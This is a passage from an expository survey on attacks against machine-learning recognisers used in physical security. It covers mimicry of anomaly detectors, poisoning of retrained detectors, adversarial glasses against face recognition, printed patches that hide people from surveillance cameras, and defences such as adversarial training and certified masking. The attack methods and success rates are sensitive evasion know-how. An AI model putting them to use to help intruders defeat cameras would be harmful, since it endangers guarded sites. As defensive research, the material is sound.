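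Wagner and Soto tried the idea on a published detector that had caught an existing attack. They first used a computer to search for an acceptable sequence that included every important step of this attack, and found none. They then noticed that the attacker could do similar harm without some of those steps. After they redefined the goal, the search found a sequence that contained nothing unfamiliar. They confirmed this against the detector's record of normal behaviour but did not build a working version of the attack. If they had stopped after the first search, they would have wrongly concluded that the detector was safe. Testers can make the same mistake whenever they define M as one known method instead of everything that would give the intruder what they want.

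The same reasoning applies to an intruder who wants to get past a fence watched by a camera system. Suppose the system has learned that people walk along the outside path during the day, and that maintenance crews sometimes put ladders against the fence on weekdays. It raises an alarm at anything else.

| Behaviour | Does the system accept it? | Does it get the intruder inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Walking along the path during the day | Yes | No |
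| Climbing the fence at night | No | Yes |
| Using a ladder on a weekday | Yes | Yes |

Only the ladder on a weekday belongs to both sets. The site can remove it from A by having the system raise an alarm at every ladder unless the control room expects a crew. This adds nuisance alarms and requires someone to keep the schedule up to date. The site can also remove it from M, for example by adding a second barrier that nobody can cross using only a ladder. An intruder would then have to do something that maintenance crews never do. A good barrier therefore makes intruders easier to recognise as well as delaying them.

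How much detail the system records also matters. Wagner and Soto pointed out that nearly all detectors of this type ignored the details of a request, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening a sensitive one. A camera system that recognises a ladder but cannot check the work schedule has a similar weakness.

The analogy is limited because nobody can list everything a person might do beside a fence. On a computer, Wagner and Soto could describe both sets exactly and have a program search for an overlap in less than a second. Designers of alarms that judge motion, which reached the market later, can still check whether an intruder could use each activity their system accepts.

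### A game in which every disguise has a price

Even where A and M overlap, the necessary disguise may take more money or effort than entry is worth to the intruder. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) accounted for this in *Adversarial Classification*, which treats recognition as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They tested their method on spam email but listed surveillance and counter-terrorism among the fields with the same problem.

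In the game, the classifier labels each case as malicious or innocent from a set of features. The adversary can change the features of malicious cases, and each change has a cost. Let x be the original case, x′ the altered one, W(x, x′) the total cost of the changes, and G the adversary's gain if the classifier accepts the result. The adversary looks for the cheapest alteration that the classifier will accept, and makes it only if

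W(x, x′) < G.

The classifier then takes its turn. When it sees a case that looks innocent, it works out which malicious cases a rational adversary would have altered to look like this, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ after alteration | malicious) = sum of P(x | malicious) over every x that the adversary would turn into x′.

If many malicious cases would end up as x′, then x′ is suspicious, however innocent it used to look.

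An invented example of a staff entrance shows how this works. The recogniser gives 3 points for unusual clothing and 2 for an unfamiliar walk, and raises an alarm at 3 points or more. Clothing scores higher because it was the better clue in records from before anyone tried to deceive the recogniser. Without a disguise, an intruder would have both. Getting in is worth 10 units to the intruder, suitable clothes cost 1, and learning to copy an employee's walk costs 20.

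| What the intruder changes | Cost | Original score | Intruder's net gain | Revised score | Intruder's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5, alarm | 0 | 5, alarm | 0 |
| Clothing | 1 | 2, accepted | 9 | 4, alarm | −1 |
| Walk | 20 | 3, alarm | −20 | 1, accepted | −10 |
| Both | 21 | 0, accepted | −11 | 0, accepted | −11 |

Under the original scoring, the intruder buys the clothes and gains 9. The defender should expect this and conclude that someone in ordinary clothes with an unfamiliar walk may well be a disguised intruder. The revised scoring therefore gives 1 point for unusual clothing and 4 for an unfamiliar walk. Changing clothes no longer works, and copying a walk would leave the intruder worse off, so the intruder does best by attempting no disguise.

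Clothing was the better clue only while nobody was trying to deceive the system. Once intruders respond, a feature that is hard to fake is more useful than one that is easy to fake, even if the easy one separated people better in the original data. The revision also changes which honest people set off alarms. An employee with a familiar walk and an unusual new coat now scores 1 instead of 3, while one with a sprained ankle and ordinary clothes scores 4 instead of 2.

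The advantage lasts only while copying a walk costs more than entry is worth. If the building contained something worth 30 units to the intruder, copying the walk would bring a net gain of 10 even under the revised scoring. The cost also differs between attackers. It is zero for someone who already walks like an employee, which is why the choice of target mattered so much in Gafurov's experiments. A feature's name may also be a poor guide to how hard the feature is to copy. In the study by Hadid and colleagues, the recogniser was supposed to identify people by their gait, but matching clothes alone let 60% of attempts through.

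Dalvi and colleagues measured the effect on real messages. One of their collections contained 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. An ordinary classifier missed 94 of the spam messages before they were altered. The researchers then let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each one, and the classifier missed all 481. A classifier designed for this adversary missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate ones.

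The redesigned classifier recovered less fully when the simulated spammer replaced words with synonyms instead. It missed 164 messages, still well above the original 94, while the ordinary classifier missed 408. How much a defender can recover depends on which changes the attacker can make.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the classifier take repeated turns. In the version with added words, the two never reached a stable state. The spammer added words typical of honest mail, so the classifier gave those words less weight. The spammer then stopped using them, the classifier gave them more weight again, and the cycle restarted. The same cycle could occur at the entrance. If intruders stopped disguising themselves and the site retrained its recogniser only on recent cases, clothing would again appear to be the better clue, and an intruder could get in by changing clothes.

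The results assume that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called perfect knowledge on the attacker's part unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker might learn about a classifier. The assumption also favours the defender, because the redesigned classifier did well against the adversary its designers had described, but a real intruder may have an easier method that the defender has not thought of.

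### Attacks on training and attacks in use

Dalvi and colleagues assumed in their main analysis that the original training data had not been tampered with. An attacker who can influence those data may be able to change what the recogniser learns, and would then need no disguise. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks partly by whether they influence training. Causative attacks do, while in exploratory attacks the attacker looks for mistakes that the finished system already makes.

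They also distinguished attacks by the harm they do. An integrity attack makes the system accept something it should stop. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes effectively unusable. These errors can include misses, but at a guarded site false alarms usually matter more. The two distinctions give four combinations, shown here with examples from physical security.

| | Integrity: the intruder gets through | Availability: the system becomes unusable |
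|---|---|---|
| **Causative: during training** | Someone repeats unusual behaviour until the system learns to accept it | Misleading training data make the system reject many genuine employees |
| **Exploratory: during use** | A reader accepts an artificial finger | Someone repeatedly provokes false alarms until staff switch the system off |

The last combination is the feint used at the National Gallery in Athens, although the alarm sensors there did not rely on machine learning. A security test that counts only missed intruders would not detect such an attack.

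Barreno and colleagues also distinguished targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones. An intruder who must pass as the head of security has a harder task than one who can pass as any employee, because every person enrolled at the door gives the second intruder another possible match.

Exploratory attackers can learn from the system's responses. Someone refused entry at a door learns that the attempt failed, and if the system displays a match score, they also learn how close they came. Barreno and colleagues noted that a few well-chosen attempts may reveal a great deal to someone who knows the learning method. They suggested watching for clusters of attempts that the system only just accepts or rejects. A door controller could do this by alerting a guard to repeated near-matches.

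Causative attacks matter most for systems that keep learning after installation. Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that treats everything within a fixed distance R of the average past observation as normal. It regularly recalculates the average, using only observations that it has accepted. An attacker can shift the average by supplying observations just inside the boundary, then move further out once the boundary has followed. If the detector starts with N honest observations, then moving the average by a distance of D × R requires at least

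M = N(e^D − 1)

observations from the attacker, where e is about 2.718.

If a system starts with 1,000 genuine observations, an attacker needs at least 1,718 false ones to shift it by one radius and 6,389 to shift it by two. Thousands of staged walks past a camera would be hard to hide, so a long record of normal activity gives some protection. A newly installed system with only 50 observations is much easier to shift, and 86 false ones might be enough to move it by one radius. The formula assumes that all new observations come from the attacker, but at a working site genuine activity would continue and normally make the shift harder.

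A site could avoid this attack by never retraining its system, but false alarms would increase as seasons, building work and staff routines changed. Barreno and colleagues proposed keeping a separate set of known intrusions and testing the system on it after each round of training. At a fence, this set might be recorded test crossings that the system is never trained on. If the system detected these crossings last month but now misses many of them, its model of normal activity has shifted too far, because of either an attacker or ordinary changes at the site.

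## 2013 to 2019: Patterns computed to mislead image recognition

By 2013 the most accurate image recognisers were deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations and learn from labelled examples how to weight them. Engineers don't choose the features these networks use, so nobody could list in advance which disguises would work against them, but someone with a copy of the network could use a computer to search for one.

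In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs and handwritten digits that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They found such a change for every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. One network labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches. Researchers call an input computed in this way an adversarial example.

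Random damage to an image has much less effect than computed changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to a set of digits that people could hardly read them, and about half were still classified correctly. Computed changes roughly a sixteenth as strong left none correct. A camera trial that covers rain, darkness and poor focus can miss this weakness, because ordinary conditions almost never produce the particular combination of changes that causes the errors.

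### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose a recogniser multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To lower the score, an attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. If there are n pixels, each shifts by ε, and the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by

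ε × m × n.

An image 100 pixels wide and 100 high has 10,000 pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. If every pixel shifts by that much and the weights have a size of 0.1, each pixel changes the score by only 0.001. But the changes are all in the same direction, so together they move the score by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. If the system raises an alarm at any score above 0, a person who used to score 6 now scores −4 and passes.

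Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. They would typically move this score by about 0.1, a hundredth as much.

An attacker who changes only part of the image has to change each pixel more. By the same formula, someone who controls 650 of the 10,000 pixels has to shift each by about 0.15 to move the score by 10, and people can see a change of that size. An adversarial patch, which is an adversarial example confined to one region of a scene, therefore tends to be conspicuous.

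To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction it implied. One kind of deep network misread about 1% of ordinary digits but 89.4% of the altered ones, which people could still read. The success of such a crude method was good evidence that deep networks behave partly like weighted sums.

Deep networks do not behave entirely like simple recognisers. The explanation assumes that a network acts as a single weighted sum for all images close to the original, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the effective weights changed many times between an image and its altered version, more often than along a random direction. The arithmetic shows that tiny changes can be enough to mislead a simple recogniser, but it does not fully explain why they mislead a deep network.

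### What the attacker knows

The calculation above requires the model's weights, which an intruder may not have. NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. Black-box attackers may still be able to submit inputs and see the answers, and this ability makes a large difference at a guarded site.

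An attacker who can see only a recognition system's outputs can try many inputs and keep the changes that help. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), tried this on a commercial online face recognition service that returned the three most likely names, each with a confidence score. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries. However, they had trained the service on only ten people, and they submitted edited image files, not photographs of someone in disguise. An attacker at a door would learn much less from each attempt, because the door only opens or stays shut, and a guard might notice repeated attempts.

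An attacker who cannot see a model's answers has to compute the change on a stand-in model. The change often works on the real model too, an effect researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of a collection of digits. Changes computed for one network misled the other in 5.9% of cases, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When the researchers strengthened the changes by more than half, the figure rose to 43%, while noise of that strength still caused errors in under 3% of cases. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the experiments to other kinds of machine learning and to commercial online classifiers.

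Researchers have offered several explanations for why an image altered to fool one network can also fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lowers one network's score will lower another's. When a deep network and a much simpler one both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. But according to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Liu and colleagues showed in 2017 that this explanation did not hold for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

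The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2019 explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute the cause to the data. In their account, images contain patterns that help to predict the right label but are easy to disturb, and different networks trained on similar images learn to rely on the same patterns.

Later experiments measured how the relationship between models affects whether attacks transfer from one to another. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), 98% of attacks transferred between models that arranged what they had learned in nearly the same way, but only 5% transferred between models trained on data that gave them unrelated arrangements. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended on whether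 two detectors of faked images shared a basic design, early training or data. *FACESEC*, an evaluation of five face recognition systems, found that knowing a network's design helps an attacker much more than knowing its training data.

Buying recognisers from two makers may protect a site less than expected if both makers adapted the same public network. Keeping the model secret also helps less if the attacker can guess which network it was built on.

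Transfer is more useful for evasion than for impersonation. The 2020 survey reports that Liu and colleagues easily found examples that made another model give a wrong answer, but that these rarely produced the specific one the attacker wanted. The difference disappears when a recogniser has only two possible answers, such as "person" and "no person", because only one of them can be wrong.

### Why a printed pattern seemed unlikely to work

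All these attackers could set the value of every pixel. An intruder in front of a camera cannot, because the image also depends on the angle, the distance, the light and the camera itself. Sharif and colleagues measured part of this problem. When a computer altered a whole face in an image file, the average change per pixel was 1.7 brightness steps. Printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, more than 13 times the change itself.

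Even so, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found that some adversarial examples worked after being printed and photographed with a phone. A network whose details they knew misread a large fraction of the photographs, although they had made no allowance for the camera when altering the images. But an intruder can't count on the conditions of the test, in which the phone pointed almost straight at the page in normal indoor light and software cropped and straightened each picture.

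### Glasses and face recognition, 2016

Sharif and colleagues tested whether someone could mislead face recognition by changing only what they wore. They chose glasses with computed colouring on the frames, because glasses are normal to wear. They had full access to the two recognisers, which they had trained themselves, one to identify 10 people and the other 143. Three of the researchers, all enrolled in both systems, wore the glasses.

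The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs per session in a room without outside windows. The wearers stood at a fixed distance, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. An evasion test succeeded if the recogniser gave any wrong name, while an impersonation test succeeded only if it named a particular person picked at random. The researchers also calculated how often impersonation would succeed if the system accepted a name only above a confidence threshold. The thresholds they chose would have rejected about 8% of genuine images.

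| People enrolled | Wearer | Evasion | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Evasion worked for every wearer, although wearer C needed larger frames against the smaller system because the ordinary ones failed in every photograph. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. With the threshold, two of the six attempts succeeded in every photograph and two in none. An intruder who could choose whom to impersonate, as in Gafurov's gait experiments, might do better than these wearers, whose targets were chosen at random.

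The last column matters most for a locked door, and the evasion column for a camera that looks for banned visitors. But such a camera would rarely see people at a fixed distance in steady light. Sharif and colleagues named street surveillance as a harder case that they had not tested, and they had not asked bystanders whether the glasses looked suspicious. In the follow-up *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues concluded that such attacks were more dangerous than earlier work had shown.

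### The sceptics, and an answer

Lu, Sibai and colleagues doubted that results from a fixed distance would hold for a moving camera. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), they used full knowledge of a detector to compute changes to pictures of stop signs, then photographed reduced-size prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector found signs altered by the most effective of three attacks 45% as often as unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it found them 96% as often, so the attack had almost no effect. They suggested that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

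The experiment did not fully support that conclusion. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. And one pattern, computed for a different recogniser, worked better at the longer distance. Lu and colleagues had shown that a pattern made for one view often fails in another, but nobody had yet ruled out that a pattern made for many views could work.

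In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues produced a pattern that kept misleading a recogniser as the view changed. Earlier methods looked for a change that misled the recogniser in a single image. Theirs simulated many views of the same object, varying the angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and looked for the change that worked best on average. Patterns that depend on one exact view score badly on this average, so the search moves away from them. Covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger and more visible change.

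They tested two 3D-printed objects on a network they had full access to, photographing each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network labelled a toy turtle as a rifle, the wrong label they had chosen at random, in 82% of the photographs and as a turtle in 2%. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59% and as a baseball in 10%. The results showed that a change of viewpoint does not always destroy the effect, but with only two objects tested, they give little indication of how often the method would work on others.

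Lu and colleagues also objected that a pattern that misleads a classifier may not mislead a detector. The turtle had misled a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. A fence camera needs a detector, which finds each object in a wide scene and then labels it. Another group's altered stop signs had misled a classifier in pictures cropped closely around the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that two standard detectors, given the same pictures and videos, found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

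Detectors are harder to mislead because they examine hundreds or thousands of overlapping areas, so even if a pattern works in one area, another may still reveal the object. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence yet that such patterns could mislead detectors. Within about a year, two groups had made stop signs that misled them.

### Hiding a person from a detector, 2019

People differ in build, clothing and posture, unlike stop signs, which always have the same shape and colours. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried to make one patch that would hide anyone who held it in front of their body. They computed it with full access to YOLOv2, a publicly available detector, and allowed for changes in size, angle and light.

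They measured its effect by adding the patch digitally to photographs of pedestrians. With the most effective patch, the detector found 26% of the people it had found in the original pictures. With a control patch of random noise, it found 87%, so covering part of the body explains only a small part of the drop. If a site's alarms depended on this detector alone, and the result carried over to its cameras, the patch would prevent about three in four alarms.

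It is much less certain whether the patch would work under other conditions. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it worked quite well in general, but gave no success rate. They noted that its effect depended on where the person held it, and that it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

A figure for single images also says little about a camera that watches someone for several seconds. If the detector had an independent 26% chance of finding the person in each frame, it would miss them in ten frames in a row only about 5% of the time. Real frames are not independent, since the same person is holding the same patch in nearly the same position, so the true figure could be much higher. Thys and colleagues did not measure it. (Researchers later tested patterns and alarms over longer stretches of video.)

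### Which limits later work removed

The first limit to weaken was the attacker's need to know the exact model. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) computed patches for several detectors and tested each on the others. They measured the results by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many people a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. On edited images, a patch computed for YOLOv2 reduced the score of a version of Faster R-CNN from 82 to 22, while a plain grey patch reduced it to 50. Transfer in the other direction could be much weaker. One patch computed for a Faster R-CNN detector reduced the score of YOLOv3, a successor to YOLOv2, from 82 to 58, while plain grey reduced it to 66.

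Researchers also moved from flat boards to clothing, which bends and creases as people walk. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), again testing against YOLOv2, reported success rates of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving.

Light and viewing angle remained a problem. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that digital tests exaggerated a patch's effect under rotation compared with physical tests of the same patch. Changes in brightness affected only the printed patch. In tests with real people, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that even the better patches were sensitive to lighting and to the wearer's pose and position. Once printed, they also transferred poorly to other models, so Wu and colleagues' results on edited images may overstate what an intruder could achieve without knowing the detector.

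Distance is the most important limit at a fence, and later work only partly overcame it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision against a printed patch rose from 60% at the closest range to 85% at nine metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reported the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres. A camera covering a typical 100-metre fence sector has to detect most intruders from much further away.

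## 2018 to 2026: Defences against computed patterns and what they guarantee

Distance and changing light make a printed pattern less effective, but a site cannot rely on either, because an intruder may come close and choose a time when the light is suitable. Researchers therefore also tried to make the recogniser harder to deceive.

### Training on the worst case

The most direct method is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed an early version in 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a single formula. Let θ be the network's settings, x an image, y its correct label, and δ a change chosen from a set S of changes the attacker may make. The loss L is a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. Training looks for

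min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The part in brackets is the attacker's task of finding the most damaging permitted change to a given image. The defender chooses the settings that minimise the average worst-case damage. Suppose one choice of settings gives an average loss of 1 on untouched images and 9 after the worst change, while another gives 2 and 4. Ordinary training would pick the first and adversarial training the second, even though the second does worse on untouched images.

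In practice the computer alternates between the two tasks. It attacks a batch of training images, adjusts the network so that it labels the altered images correctly, and then attacks the adjusted network with the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network labelled 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network still labelled 45.8% correctly when an attacker with full knowledge of it could shift every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. An ordinary network gets almost none right under such an attack.

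Training also took roughly eight times as long, because the attack used seven steps per batch, each about as much work as an ordinary training step. The network had to be large too, because small networks trained against strong attacks gave the same answer to every image.

If the computer always found the worst permitted change, a low enough loss would prove that no permitted change could succeed. It finds strong changes, but nobody can be sure they are the worst. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and never found a change that was much more damaging. This is good evidence but not proof, and it covers only the faint changes in S, which do not include patches.

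An attacker without access to the model did far worse. Changes computed on an ordinarily trained copy of the network left the defended network's accuracy at 86.0%, almost the same as with no attack, while changes computed on an adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. An intruder using a stand-in model would therefore want one trained the same way as the target.

Better training data and more computing later raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 73.71%, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The same study concluded that more computing would never bring the figure to 100%. People also misread many of the altered images that the best network got wrong, so the attack had arguably changed what those pictures showed.

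### Removing the suspicious region

A patch is confined to one area, so a defender can try to find that area and blank it out before the image reaches the recogniser. Some programs look for unusually sharp contrast between neighbouring pixels. Others use a second network, trained either to outline patches or to learn what ordinary images look like and flag whatever does not fit. A site can add such a program to a camera system without retraining the recogniser.

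*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine of these defences on pictures of pedestrians, using 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average precision for people wearing patches was 31 out of 100. The three best defences raised it to about 76. One of the three, PAD, needed about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a live camera.

PAD also did worse than many of the other defences on photographs of printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. With a camera watching a fence, this mistake would hide an intruder who carried no pattern.

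The defences helped least against patches designed to look like ordinary pictures. The best defence raised average precision from 73 to 83 against one such kind, and from 37 to 79 against a conspicuous kind. But the natural-looking patch hid far fewer people even without a defence, as its higher starting precision shows. An intruder therefore has to choose between a strong pattern that defences often find and a discreet one that often fails to hide the wearer.

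A defence trained on past patches can also fail badly on new ones. One scored 4 against a kind of patch missing from its training data. After retraining on a more varied collection that still lacked that kind, it scored 71.

### What happened when attackers adapted

All these scores come from patches designed to mislead the detector without taking the defence into account. Athalye, who had led the work on the 3D-printed turtle, had already shown how misleading such scores can be. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), he, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The developers of each had argued that it would resist an attacker with full knowledge of it. Six failed completely, and a seventh failed partly.

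An attacker normally calculates which small change to the image will increase the network's error, makes it, and repeats the process. All seven defences disrupted that calculation but left the network just as easy to mislead, so the protection disappeared once attackers found another way to do the calculation. The developers of one defence had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

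The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, and their developers had made modest claims for them. Adding a second defence to adversarial training could reduce accuracy under attack. One combination appeared to give 80% accuracy, but this fell to 30% against an attack designed for it, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The combined network had been trained against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

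Defenders have to show that no attack works, so a test is weak evidence unless someone who knows the whole defence has seriously tried to defeat it. If the developers then change the defence, someone has to try again. Sandia gives similar advice for sensors, although attackers don't have a published copy of a fence sensor to practise on.

Athalye and colleagues recommend that testers count the most successful attack for each image, because different attacks may work on different images. If two attacks each mislead a recogniser on 30% of images, with no overlap, an attacker who picks the better one each time succeeds on 60%. The recogniser's accuracy is then 40%, although testing either attack alone would have given 70%.

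They also listed five signs that a test attack is too weak. For example, an attack that may change every pixel without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is at fault. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the list misses some cases, so passing it does not prove that a defence is sound.

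Patch defences have fared much like the seven defences of 2018. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on ten patch defences, all fitted to the detector Faster R-CNN. The best reached an average precision of 64, compared with 37 for the undefended detector. A defence that smooths areas of sharp contrast scored 24, worse than no defence. The same defence had scored 81 on the same type of detector in the benchmark of nine defences, where the patches were not designed to defeat it. The two tests also used different patches and pictures, so adaptation may not explain the whole drop.

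Li and colleagues did not test PAD, which the benchmark had found relatively resistant to adaptive attacks. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several defences in physical tests.

### A proof for one patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, known or unknown, can change the answer on a given input. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gave such a proof for image classifiers. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence and can place one square patch, with any content, anywhere in the image. The defender needs to know only the patch's maximum size.

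The method covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and arranges them so that at least one must hide the whole patch. If the image is n pixels wide, the patch is at most p pixels wide, and there are k mask positions across the image, then

distance between masks: s = (n − p + 1) ÷ k, rounded up,

width of each mask: m = p + s − 1.

A patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of an image 224 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, s is 33 and m is 64. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63, so it hides any patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier. The second starts at pixel 33 and hides any patch that starts between pixels 33 and 65, and so on across the image. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks.

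In the first round, the software makes 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and has the classifier label them all. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.

Suppose a patch on a picture of a person causes the classifier to label the picture "fox". The classifier also labels 34 of the masked copies "fox". It labels one copy, whose mask hides the patch, "person", and another, whose mask hides only part of the patch, "dog". In a second round, the software takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds each mask again, one at a time.

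On the "person" copy, the first mask already hides the patch, so all 36 new labels are "person" and the software returns that answer. On the "dog" copy, one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the label "person", so the labels differ and the software discards "dog". If the software discards every label that differs from the first-round majority in this way, it returns the majority label.

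The proof needs one condition. On the untouched image, the classifier must give the correct label under every possible pair of masks. The software could return a wrong label in only three ways, and the condition rules out each of them:

- All the first-round labels could agree on a wrong answer. But one mask hides the patch, and the classifier labels that copy correctly.
- A wrong dissenting label could survive the second round. But one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the correct label, which breaks the agreement.
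- A wrong majority label could win by default. But the copy with the patch hidden would then have been a dissenter with the correct label. All its second-round labels would have agreed, and the software would have returned that label first.

To certify a test image, the software checks each mask alone and every pair of different masks. The order within a pair makes no difference, so there are

36 + (36 × 35 ÷ 2) = 36 + 630 = 666

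checks. If the classifier fails even one, the image gets no certificate.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Without the defence, their best classifier was right on 84.8% of images. The last two rows of the table come from a sample of 500 images.

| What the attacker may add | Correct without an attack | Proved correct under any such attack |
|---|---|---|
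| One square, 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| One rectangle of any shape, 1% | 85.4% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The defence therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point, far less than adversarial training did on CIFAR-10. Earlier certified methods reached at most about 55% accuracy without an attack and 26% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. With only ten categories, which is closer to what a fence camera needs, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy against a 2% patch was 96.4%.

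The defence slows recognition. With 36 masks, the software took about 0.67 seconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

The 62.1% is a minimum. The defended classifier correctly labels another 21.8% of images when there is no attack, but there is no proof of whether it would still do so under attack. Certification also requires the correct label, which is known in testing but not when a camera is in use. A guard therefore cannot tell whether the proof covers the image on the screen. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch, once the system is in use.

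Some certified defences guarantee only that an attack will be detected. This is easier, and one of them reached 74.3% on ImageNet with the same masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this guarantee to many images that earlier methods could not certify, including some that the classifier mislabels. At a guarded site, a warning may be enough because someone can check. But an intruder can also trigger warnings deliberately as a distraction.

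### Why a hidden person is harder to certify

PatchCleanser assumes that the masked copies of an untampered image will agree. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extended it to images with several labels, but a fence camera needs a detector, which outlines each person it finds. With a detector, disagreement between copies is normal, because if a mask covers a distant person, the detector correctly reports nobody in that copy. The condition about pairs of masks would therefore fail for anyone who appears small enough to be hidden by a single mask.

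*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) needs the detector to find a person in only one version of the image. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. This gives 120 masked copies in addition to the original. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two copies is free of the patch, and the detector should find the person there if enough of them is visible. The software does not need the patch's size or shape as input.

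It then removes duplicates, because the detector may find the same person dozens of times. It drops an outline found in a masked copy if more than 60% of that outline's area lies inside one found in the original image. An attacker might exploit this by making the detector draw a misleading outline in the original image that replaces a good one. The certificate therefore counts only outlines with less than 60% of their area outside the real object. Any outline that covers more than 60% of one of these must overlap the object at least slightly, so some detection always remains on the object.

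Testers certify an object by repeating this check for every place the patch could be. The table shows the share of objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the image. Both collections contain everyday photographs. One has 20 kinds of object, and its threshold was set to find 80% of objects when there was no attack, while the other has 80 kinds and a threshold set to find 60%.

| Position of the patch | 20 kinds of object | 80 kinds of object |
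|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 68.0% | 34.9% |
| Close to it | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| On it | 22.5% | 11.7% |

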